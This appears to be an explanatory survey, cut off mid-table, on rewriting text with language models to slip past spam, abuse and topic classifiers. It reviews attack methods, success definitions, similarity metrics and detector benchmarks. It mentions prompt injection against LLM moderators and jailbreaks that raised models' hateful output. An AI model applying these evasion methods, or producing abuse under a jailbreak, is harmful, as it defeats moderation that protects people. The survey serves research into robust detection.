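# Rewriting text with language models to evade abuse and topic classifiers

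## How text classifiers work and how they are attacked

A text classifier is a program that gives a text a label. E-mail providers use classifiers to keep spam out of the inbox, social platforms use them to find hateful or fraudulent posts, and companies use them to send customer complaints to the right department. People have been rewording messages to get them past classifiers for about as long as classifiers have existed. A large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and rephrase on request, makes this rewording easy in whatever tone or style the sender wants. Whether the new wording also gets the label the sender wants depends on how the classifier turns words into a label and on what the sender can find out about it.

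### From text to score to label

Most classifiers work in two steps. The program computes a score, a number that stands for how strongly the text resembles some class, and then compares the score with a threshold. The spam filters of the early 2000s show the arithmetic most plainly. A naive Bayes filter learns from labelled mail how often each word turns up in spam and how often in legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write its score as a sum:

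$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i} \log\frac{P(X_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

The first term reflects the proportion of all mail that is spam. Each feature $X_i$ (in the simplest case, a word) adds a weight. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another once the class is known. A word that occurs twenty times as often in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of ln 20, or about 3.0. A word five times as common in legitimate mail has a weight of about −1.6, so two such words cancel the first. The filter marks the message as spam if the total exceeds the threshold.

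The operator chooses the threshold. A lower threshold blocks more spam but also raises the false alarm rate, the share of acceptable texts that the classifier flags. Lowd and Meek set theirs so that the filters flagged 10% of legitimate mail. They concede that this sounds excessive, and attribute some of it to users who had mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam is. Some filters have two thresholds, such as SpamBayes, a widely used filter at the time, which labels a message "unsure" if its score falls between them. A classifier with many labels usually computes a score for each and returns the label with the highest score.

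The same methods are used for abuse detection, which separates prohibited text from acceptable text, and for topic classification, which sorts text by subject. POPFile, a mail sorter by the programmer John Graham-Cumming, did both at once. Its users defined their own types of mail, such as "spam, personal, work, knitting" (Graham-Cumming, 2003, *The Spammer’s Compendium*).

Abuse and topic classifiers differ in how their labels are used. An abuse label can lead to a post's removal, a human review or an appeal, so a false alarm can silence an innocent user. A topic label is used to file or route a text, and a mistake more often means delay. An attacker evading abuse detection mostly needs to get the text out of one class, while an attacker who wants it filed under a particular topic has to get one specific label out of several.

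### Why the operator cannot simply lower the threshold

A hypothetical platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 (1%) are abusive. Its classifier catches 90% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 9,000 abusive posts and 9,900 of the 990,000 acceptable ones, so only about 48% of its flags are correct.

Both error rates are plausible. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* reports that the better of two spam filters from 1998 caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. The poor result comes from the low base rate, which is the share of posts that are abusive. If 10% of the posts were abusive, the same classifier would make 90,000 correct flags and 9,000 false ones, so 91% of its flags would be right.

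Now suppose the operator lowers the threshold to catch some of the 1,000 abusive posts the classifier missed, and it then catches 95% of abuse and flags 3% of acceptable posts (these numbers are also invented). The classifier finds 500 more abusive posts but makes 19,800 more false flags. Reviewers must read about 40 extra acceptable posts for each extra abusive one, and the share of flags that are correct drops to 24%.

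To evade a classifier, an attacker only needs to push an abusive post's score slightly below the threshold, not make the post look harmless. So many acceptable posts score in that range that the operator cannot lower the threshold without flagging too many of them.

### Four kinds of classifier

Word-count filters such as naive Bayes use the least information about a text. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) describes the usual "bag of words" model, in which the filter reduces a message to a set of features, mostly words and phrases, and ignores their order. Such a filter is fast and easy to retrain, but if its features are single words, it gives a sentence the same score as a random shuffle of its words.

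Fine-tuned transformers are neural networks that take word order into account and represent each word according to the other words in the text. BERT, the best known of those used for classification, is first trained on a large body of text, and developers then fine-tune it on labelled examples of the task. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), a BERT model trained on 120,000 news items assigned 94.6% of test items to the correct one of four topics. The need for labelled examples is a weakness where abuse changes quickly. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), notes that people must label thousands of examples by hand, and that these classifiers may catch a specific insult yet miss sarcasm or coded language.

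An operator can instead prompt an LLM for a label by giving it the platform's written policy together with the post. If the policy changes, the operator can update the prompt without retraining the model. Kath and colleagues judge this too slow and expensive for every post on a large platform, so smaller models handle most posts and LLMs handle the ambiguous ones. An LLM that answers "abusive" or "acceptable" also has no threshold for the operator to set, and any bias towards one label comes from its training. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which some older instruction-tuned models, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few texts abusive, while models further tuned on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many. The models erred in the same direction across datasets and prompts. Because the LLM receives the post as text alongside the policy, an attacker can also try prompt injection,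 which means placing text in the input that the LLM treats as an instruction or as authoritative.

Decision models, the newest kind, take a text, a question and a set of allowed answers, and return only an answer of the permitted type. Interest in them took off in September 2026, when TypeSafe AI released a model called Jev. OpenAI and Amazon soon offered competing models. OpenAI's service returns a probability that a condition is true, a choice among fixed options or a score against a rubric (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). Box, a document-storage company, uses it to classify and route business documents, and sends the less confident cases to human reviewers. Prices are low, at 10 cents per million input tokens (word fragments) for OpenAI's model and 4.2 cents for Jev, according to Willison (2026) in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*.

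Content moderation was an early application of decision models. The Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*, describes PolicyLM-1.7B, a small model from the company Musubi that applies a policy written in plain English to a message in under 50 milliseconds. It returns a yes or no for each category and needs no retraining when the policy changes. Decision models offer much of an LLM's flexibility at the volumes that word-count filters and BERT used to handle. When a model returns a probability, however, someone still has to set a threshold by deciding, for example, whether 0.7 is enough to take a post down.

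### What an attacker may know and do

An attacker's options depend on how much access they have to the classifier. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) defines white-box access, the most favourable case for the attacker, as access to the model's structure, parameters and even training data. Such access used to be implausible for a commercial filter. It is less so for a model like PolicyLM, whose weights anyone can download, although a platform's exact policy text may stay private.

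In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and observe the classifier's output. With score access, the attacker learns from every attempt, because a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 shows that a change helped even though the label stayed the same. With label-only access, most attempts return the same label as before, so the attacker can't tell whether a change helped. Someone posting to a social platform normally has label-only access at best, and learns at most whether the post stayed up.

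Queries also take resources, and a platform can cut off an account that submits too many. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spam e-mails delivered, but say even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, they reject the assumption that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and study how an attacker could learn enough about it to build an attack. Researchers are still studying attacks that combine label-only access with a small query budget, as the title of *LBA: Textual Hard-Label Adversarial Attack under Low Query Budgets* (2026) indicates ("hard-label" means label-only).

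All of this concerns evasion, in which the attacker changes the text given to a trained classifier but not the classifier itself. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data to change the classifier. The older spam literature used "poisoning" loosely for both, and the two are hard to separate when a filter keeps learning from incoming mail. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) tested a filter that automatically retrained on its own decisions. He flooded it with nonsense messages to dilute what it had learned about spam, and the share of spam it caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. He called the attack real but impractical, because it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered. Later in 2006, Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* described a more specific weakness. POPFile counted every repetition of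 a word within a message, while filters such as SpamBayes counted the word once, and spammers could exploit this difference.

### Random words and feedback, 2004 to 2019

Before LLMs, attackers evaded classifiers far more effectively by using feedback from the classifier than by making random additions to the text, which achieved little. The same applies to attacks that use LLMs.

Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that the only two ways past a Bayesian filter are to add more good words or to use fewer bad ones. Adding good words is easier because the sales pitch can stay the same. But Graham had argued in 2002 that the most helpful good words, such as the names of a recipient's friends or the jargon of the recipient's job, differ from person to person, and that spammers have no way of knowing them.

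Graham-Cumming tested this against POPFile in 2004. He added random words to a short spam message, and 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then included a hidden remote image that signaled when a message had reached the reader, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the outcomes. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message delivered. Sending that many messages to reach one inbox is impractical, and the attacker gets no feedback if the mail program does not load remote images. Both attacks added words to the message, but the successful one chose them using information about the filter.

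Wittel and Wu reported an exception the same year. They added words to one short spam message and tested 1,000 variants at each length against two filters. CRM114 caught every variant, but SpamBayes passed 858 of the 1,000 as legitimate when 400 random dictionary words were added, and 943 when only 100 common English words were added. Blind additions can therefore work against some filters. It is doubtful how much weight this result can bear, because it rests on a single source message, and critics objected that the test e-mails had minimal headers, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. Wittel and Wu also suggested that spammers might one day use language generation to rewrite a message using "good" words.

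Lowd and Meek's study is the most careful of the group. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but they set those weights by different criteria. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words spammers would need to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

| How the attacker chose the words | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
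|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | 0 | made detection more likely | made detection more likely |
| Best guess from public text and spam archives | 0 | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by querying | about 3,100 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Best words found by querying | about 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Random words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Educated guessing did far better, so an attacker without feedback is not necessarily helpless. But the two figures for guessing overstate how well such an attacker would do, because the best word list for one filter was the worst for the other, and a spammer without feedback could not tell which filter was in place. Using a list drawn from Reuters news articles, the attacker needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against the other filter.

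The maximum-entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists an attacker who can query it. Retraining on attacked messages restored both filters to roughly their original performance, assuming the operator retrains faster than spammers find new words.

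Neural classifiers are also vulnerable. From about 2018, researchers automated a different kind of change, swapping words for near-synonyms until the label changes. TextFooler, built by Jin and colleagues, uses the classifier's scores to find the words its decision most depends on and to pick replacements. Against BERT on the four news topics, it cut accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. The texts averaged 43 words, and TextFooler changed 22% of the words and used about 357 queries per text. When Jin and colleagues chose the words to change at random but still used the scores to pick replacements, BERT got 80.8% right. The altered texts also transferred poorly between classifiers. BERT correctly labelled 88% to 90% of the film reviews that had fooled one of two simpler networks, which is close to its normal accuracy.

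An attack counted as a success if the classifier returned any of the three wrong topics, so the 12.5% figure does not measure control over which one it returns. The altered texts may also not have kept their meaning. Jin and colleagues reported that human judges found altered film reviews very similar to the originals (0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1). Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, instead showed crowd workers individual word substitutions made by TextFooler and three similar attacks. TextFooler scored best, but workers at least somewhat agreed that its substitutions preserved the meaning in fewer than a quarter of cases. Since an attack usually changes several words, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks contained at least one substitution that did not preserve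 the meaning by this test.

That standard is strict, because a text can still be acceptable with one clumsy synonym, and the estimate treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues also report a result that needs neither assumption. BERT-Attack, one of the four attacks, originally set no minimum similarity between a replacement word and the original. When they required moderate similarity, its success rate on the news topics fell from 79% to 21%.

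## When a rewritten text counts as an evasion

Hauser and colleagues showed with a stricter synonym rule that an attack success rate means little unless researchers define success.

### The definition

Take an original text $x$ with true label $y$, and a classifier $f$ that labels it correctly, so that $f(x) = y$. A rewrite $x'$ evades $f$ when three conditions hold:

- **Error:** $f(x') \neq y$, so the classifier now returns a different label.
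- **Label:** the true label of $x'$ is still $y$.
- **Purpose:** $x'$ still does what $x$ was meant to do with its readers.

The true label $y$ is the one the platform's policy, properly applied, gives the text. If the attacker wants a particular target label $t$, the error condition becomes $f(x') = t$. Requiring $f(x) = y$ keeps an attack from getting credit for mistakes the classifier was already making. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) applies the same rule to targeted attacks against misinformation filters, since an attacker doesn't need to rewrite a text that already passes the filter.

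A rewrite can meet the purpose condition and fail the label condition. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label, so the classifier is correct if its answer changes too. A rewrite can also meet the label condition and fail the purpose condition. A match report that names the wrong winner is still about sport, but a newspaper could not use it.

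In most experiments, researchers check that the rewrite keeps the original's meaning and assume, without relabeling it, that it keeps the label too. This is reasonable for factual claims, because a rewrite that makes the same assertion is as true or false as the original. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) requires a wrong output, a similarity score above a threshold, an unchanged core assertion and coherent text. An insult, however, may assert very little, and much of what makes it abusive is its tone, which a rewrite changes.

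Four other uses of LLMs resemble evasion. Someone who has a model write new abuse has no $x$ to stay faithful to and can keep any output that gets past the classifier. Jailbreaking an LLM succeeds when the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse, whether or not a classifier checks the answer, though an attacker may need to jailbreak a model that refuses to reword abuse. Hiding that a machine wrote a text and disguising which person wrote it both fit the formula if $y$ is "machine-written" or an author's name. But those labels record where a text came from, which rewording can't change, so there is no need to check whether the rewrite also made the text less harmful.

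### Four hard cases

Suppose a model rewrites a crude post about a colleague's intelligence as a remark that the colleague's report could have been clearer. The insult is gone and the text is less harmful, so the classifier is right to pass it. But a polite rewrite can still express contempt. If the policy prohibits demeaning people, a condescending version still breaks it, and a classifier that passes it has made an error. LLMs often soften text more than an attacker wants. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) reports that models replaced crude wording with euphemisms too remote from the original to be useful.

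It is harder to decide whether a threat rewritten as a hint counts as an evasion. Suppose the new message mentions, in a friendly tone, a place that only the target has reason to fear. The target still understands the threat, so the harm has not shrunk, and by the target's judgement the classifier missed it. Yet a stranger would see nothing wrong with the words, and a classifier that flagged them would also flag many innocent mentions of places. On this second view, the classifier did what a text classifier can do, and the moderation system failed because it judged the message without its context. The first view is right for counting harm to people, but the second is more useful for deciding what to repair, because retraining on the same kind of text would not help. Researchers have to state whose judgement determines $y$, because otherwise readers can't tell which view the success rate reflects.

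Making an unsolicited sales message polite seems to be an evasion, because the message is spam if the recipient never asked for it, whatever its tone. But filters are trained on users' reports, so if recipients stop reporting the polite version, its training label changes. The rewrite may also have reduced the harm, if it removed a false claim about the price along with the pushy tone. Fraud is a much clearer case, since a polite request for a password is as dangerous as a rude one.

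Finally, suppose an LLM rewrites a post claiming that a remedy cures a disease so that it says the remedy does not. If a misinformation classifier changes its label, the new label is correct and the attacker has usually gained nothing. However, readers who know the sender may take the denial as irony and still understand the original claim. A topic classifier should label both versions as health, so a changed label is an error even if the rewrite is useless to the sender.

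Some standard test data contain this ambiguity too. In one of the misinformation tasks that Przybyła and colleagues use, an article counts as non-credible if it comes from a hyperpartisan outlet, but the classifier's only evidence is the writing style. If a neutral rewording of such an article is classified as credible, the outlet is still the same, but the text may no longer contain evidence of its bias.

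### Why the changes need not be small

Much research on fooling classifiers requires the altered input to stay very close to the original. The requirement comes from work on images, where a change too faint to see can alter the label a classifier assigns. It is also convenient, because researchers can assume that two nearly identical images share the same true label without asking anyone to check.

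Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers are bound by such a rule. They distinguished five sets of rules by what the attacker may submit.

| Rule | What the attacker must respect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | People cannot tell the result from a given original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | The content of a given original survives, however visible the changes | Restreaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
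| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Innocuous-sounding audio that gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers the required content | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research", Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from an original. They found none, although well over fifty papers on defences had assumed something close to this requirement. They grant that a subtle attack can be easier to deny and may last longer before anyone notices, but an attacker who cannot manage a subtle change will use an obvious one. In their best-known example, researchers had designed stickers to make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, when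 knocking the sign over is easier and needs no knowledge of machine learning.

Requiring a rewrite to stay close to the original is even odder for text. As Morris and colleagues point out, two different strings of text are never entirely indistinguishable, and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a close rewrite may not keep the original's label. A sender has no reason to keep eight words out of ten, and a limit on edits would exclude wholesale rewording, which LLMs are good at.

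Rewriting falls under the content-preserving rule if the sender needs one particular message to arrive, and under the content-constrained rule if any message carrying the advertisement will do. Gilmer and colleagues class e-mail spam as content-constrained. A definition built around a fixed $x$ therefore understates the spammer's freedom, because a spammer can drop a message that fails to get past the classifier and write a different one.

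How natural a rewrite has to look also depends on who will read it. Viewers of a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and put up with odd cropping. People who share a coded vocabulary would likewise tolerate strange wording, but the target of a phishing e-mail must not notice anything wrong.

### How researchers measure whether meaning survived

People cannot rate every one of tens of thousands of rewrites, so researchers use automatic substitutes. The simplest is edit distance. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

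$$\text{Char}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

Edit distance is a sensible measure for misspellings, which readers correct without thinking, but a poor one for rewording. Inserting "not" and a space into the 22-character sentence "The meeting is at noon" takes four edits and gives a similarity of 1 − 4/26, or about 0.85, even though the new sentence means the opposite. The faithful paraphrase "We gather at midday" scores below one third.

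Embedding similarity is meant to compare the meanings of two texts. A model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. TextFooler uses an encoder whose scores correlate at 0.78 with human similarity ratings on a standard benchmark. Measures of this kind handle opposites poorly because words like "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that a text could pass a check based on BERTScore, which compares two texts through the vectors of their individual words, after an adjective was swapped for its antonym.

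Some similarity scores are learned. BLEURT, a neural model built to grade machine translation and similar output, was trained on examples that include contradictions, so it should give a lower score when a rewrite inserts "not". The newest option is to ask an LLM judge directly whether two texts mean the same thing.

Each of these measures needs a cut-off if it is to decide which rewrites are valid. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion object that nobody has a principled way to choose one, least of all for something as subtle as credibility. Their benchmark, BODEGA, avoids the choice. It counts only rewrites that change the classifier's label and then grades them by similarity:

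$$\text{BODEGA} = \text{Confusion} \times \text{Semantic} \times \text{Character}$$

Confusion is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. The semantic score is BLEURT, and the character score is calculated with the formula above. For example, a rewrite that changes the label and has a semantic score of 0.8 and a character score of 0.9 gets an overall score of 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An attack's overall result is the average score across all attempted texts, including failures.

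A second rewrite might also score 0.8 for meaning but reuse so little of the original's wording that it scores only 0.3 for characters. Its overall score would be 0.24. An attack that always reworded this heavily would have to succeed three times as often to match one whose rewrites were all like the first.

The character score penalizes complete rewrites enough to change rankings. In tests by Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, complete LLM rewrites of propaganda sentences changed BERT's label in 56% of cases, against 35% for word swaps, but their overall score was lower (0.156 against 0.231). Part of that gap is justified, because the LLM rewrites preserved meaning less well (0.54 against 0.72). Without the character score, though, the LLM rewrites score higher, at about 0.30 against 0.25. The character score helps by giving credit for look-alike letters that a semantic model may misread, but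 for LLM rewriting it mostly brings back the rule that edits must be small.

### What people made of published attacks

Human ratings depend heavily on the question asked. Jin and colleagues' judges gave TextFooler high ratings when asked how similar its texts were to the originals. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar just because few words differ. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28. GeneticAttack, which breeds variants of a text and keeps the most promising, averaged 2.70.

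They then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to levels that matched human judgement and added a grammar checker. The new texts averaged about 4, and the success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets. Most of the fall came from the stricter limit on word swaps, since removing that limit alone raised the success rate to 53–87%. So BERT was fairly robust to synonym swaps that people accept. Morris and colleagues left open how it fares against full paraphrases.

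Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger test, with 378 participants and nine word-replacement attacks on reviews. Participants gave 28% of the attacked texts a different sentiment label from the original's, but they also disagreed with the official label on 11% of unaltered texts, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points. Results varied widely by attack. For BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to fill in words, participants chose the expected label only 55% of the time, close to chance. For TextFooler they did so 86% of the time, which was not significantly lower than the rate for unaltered reviews.

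TextFooler thus did well on the label condition, but its average score for preserving meaning was 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. A review can remain recognisably negative while its details turn to nonsense, which is a failure for an attacker who wants to say something specific.

Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts, compared with 21% of the originals. The questionnaire had told them that some texts might be altered, which probably made them more watchful than someone scrolling through a feed. The texts were English reviews of at most 50 words, and none was a fluent LLM rewrite.

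The clearest warning about automatic measures comes from InCrediblAE, a competition described in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Six teams attacked three classifiers on five misinformation tasks, and the organisers ranked them by average BODEGA score. Annotators then judged 100 of each team's successful rewrites from the fact-checking task, all made against a classifier that the organisers had trained to resist attacks. The first column of figures below is the average over all tasks, and the others are for the fact-checking task with that classifier.

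| Team | Main kind of change | Overall BODEGA score | Labels changed | Semantic score | Meaning kept, by human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Words | 0.75 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Words | 0.71 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Characters and spacing | 0.49 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | Words | 0.48 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Characters and words | 0.38 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% |
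| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.35 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% |

The human ranking almost reverses the automatic one. This is partly because SINAI came last in the automatic ranking, largely for changing fewer labels, which is a fair reason to rank it low. A bigger problem is that the automatic semantic scores didn't match human judgments of meaning. TextTrojaners scored 0.84 but kept the meaning in 7% of the judged samples, while MMU_NLP scored 0.78 and kept it in 96%. Multiplying the share of labels changed by the share of meanings kept gives a rough rate of real evasions: about 65% for MMU_NLP, 62% for TurQUaz, 50% for SINAI and between 7% and 14% for the other three.

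Fact-checking is a severe test because changing 1990 to 1991 barely changes a similarity score but produces a different claim. The organisers chose this task because it was the hardest for automatic measures. The annotators' initial agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The teams in the table that scored best in the human evaluation mostly changed characters rather than words. The organisers did not measure whether readers would distrust text with oddly shaped letters.

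### LLMs as judges of meaning

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used LLMs to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. The results are encouraging where equivalence is fairly clear-cut. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares an automatic check that includes an LLM with human judgement on reworded mathematics problems and factual questions, and finds 92% to 98% agreement. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an LLM judge and two annotators rated the same 150 examples. Kappa was 0.68 between the judge and one annotator, 0.64 between the judge and the other, and 0.63 between the two annotators. The judge therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, though the annotators disagreed quite often.

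Two judges can also differ over the same rewrites. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), which concerns paraphrasing to weaken an author's stylistic traces, reports that two LLM judges found the meaning intact in 94.8% of rewrites on average. GPT-4.1 rejected 2.4%, so the other judge must have rejected 8%, more than three times as many. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low consistency between verdicts when researchers reworded the judge's instructions without changing the task, so LLM judges may be poorly suited to deciding whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning.

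Researchers also have to decide how strictly to define "the same meaning". *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) studies guard models, classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of an LLM, and shows that their scores shift between paraphrases. In one pair, the score drops from 0.96 for "I cannot assist with that" to 0.72 for "Let's move on to another topic". The first sentence declines a request and the second changes the subject. As with the softened insult, whether the drop is an error depends on whether those count as the same act.

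None of these checks tested a judge on veiled threats or softened insults, where the answer depends on the reader. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical procedure for deciding when an LLM may replace human annotators, but researchers would have to run it on abusive text before relying on an LLM to judge abuse. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used a more careful human evaluation, in which four evaluators judged separately whether a text was still toxic, how well it kept the original's meaning and how natural it sounded. A polite rewrite that was no longer toxic therefore could not count as a success just because it stayed on topic.

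## Machine-written abuse and how well detectors recognise it

Someone with no existing abusive text to reword can ask an LLM to write new abuse. This works only if the model complies and the detector misses the result. Detectors recognise openly hateful machine-written text fairly well, often better than hateful posts by people. They do much worse when the hostility is only implied, or when an attacker uses feedback from the detector to alter the text.

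### Training text and text in use

Most abuse detectors learn from human posts, often from a single platform. Distribution shift is the difference between this training text and the text a classifier meets in use. If texts $x$ and their true labels $y$ come from a distribution $P$, the error rate of a classifier $f$ is

$$\text{Err}_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[f(x) \neq y]$$

Training lowers this error on the distribution that the training data came from, but it does not guarantee a lower error on a different $P$, such as one that includes LLM output. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) state the common view that detectors trained on human text frequently misclassify toxic text from LLMs.

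*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared the vocabulary of four ChatGPT models with that of 240 human writers on six measures. The models differed from the human writers on all six, and the newer models differed most. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports that machine texts form a compact cluster, while human texts are scattered across many styles and subjects.

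But a shift doesn't necessarily raise the error rate. If machine-written insults resemble text that a detector already scores highly, it will catch a larger share of them than of human insults, which include slang, private jokes and half-finished arguments.

LLMs could already write convincing abuse in 2022. *ToxiGen* (2022) is a dataset of more than 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups, written by GPT-3 and balanced between toxic and harmless. People who reviewed part of the dataset mistook 90.5% of the machine-written examples for human writing. Further training on ToxiGen improved existing hate classifiers on three sets of human-written text.

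### HateBench

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of detectors on machine-written hate. They sent six LLMs six short requests about each of 34 identity groups, three asking for something negative and three for something neutral or positive. Each model answered every request three times in its normal state and three times under each of two jailbreaks, producing 11,016 outputs in total.

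Two researchers labelled each output and a third settled disagreements. They used the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which covers language that attacks or demeans people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.846 (1 is perfect). They labelled 3,641 texts hateful and 4,197 not hateful, and set aside 3,178 refusals. The share of hateful outputs rose from 9% in the normal state to 45% under a jailbreak.

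Shen and colleagues then ran eight detectors on the 7,838 remaining texts. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of hateful texts caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Each detector's overall score is the average of its separate scores for the hateful and harmless classes. TweetHate, an open model trained on Twitter data, came first with 0.864, followed by OpenAI's Moderation service (0.852), Meta's LFTW (0.825) and Google's Perspective (0.821). The weakest, a version of the open-source Detoxify, scored 0.730. The top four detectors' scores depended heavily on who or what had written the text.

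| Source of the texts | Perspective | Moderation | LFTW | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Dolly2 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| OPT | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| People (Reddit, Twitter, YouTube) | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Detectors did better on machine text than on human posts, with two exceptions in the table. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because crowd workers labelled the human posts and three specialists labelled the machine texts. Machine-written hate also seems to be blunt. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for text that detectors would miss, Moderation and TweetHate still scored 0.91 and 0.89 on a small sample, but Perspective fell to 0.72.

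Much of the drop in detectors' scores on GPT-4's text came from false alarms, so the low scores don't show that better models write hate that detectors miss. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 0.815 for GPT-3.5 to 0.463 for GPT-4. The jailbreaks had asked for swearing, so some of this profanity is a product of the test. Enthusiastic compliments full of swear words are a real difficulty for detectors, but wrongly flagging them doesn't let abuse through.

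In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 with their refusals disabled turn neutral sentences into toxic ones. The models complied but kept reusing the same insults. One Qwen3 model used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most frequent one in the human-written data appeared 6,080 times. The researchers were producing training data and did not test detectors, but such a repetitive vocabulary should be easy to recognise.

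### Hostility without slurs

Detectors depend heavily on individual words. Shen and colleagues masked words one at a time and measured how much each detector's score changed. The most influential words were mostly names of identity groups and derogatory terms such as "inferior" and "burden". A post that implies its hostility may contain no derogatory terms. Each of its sentences could appear in a legitimate debate, and the reader infers the hateful conclusion. To catch the post, a detector has to make the same inference. If it treats the words themselves as signs of abuse, it will flag the legitimate debate too.

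*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested twelve systems, including older hate classifiers, general LLMs and guard models, on four versions of 4,745 hateful posts. The first version is the original post. In the second, LLMs recast the position behind the post as a reasonable-sounding argument that leaves its conclusion unsaid. The other two are vaguer versions of that argument. Three annotators checked 500 examples of each rewritten version to see whether a reader could still infer the hostile position.

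| Version | Detected, average of 12 systems | Detected by GPT-5-mini | Valid, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hateful post | 76.8% | 91.6% | not checked |
| Argument that names the group | 43.5% | 70.4% | 85% |
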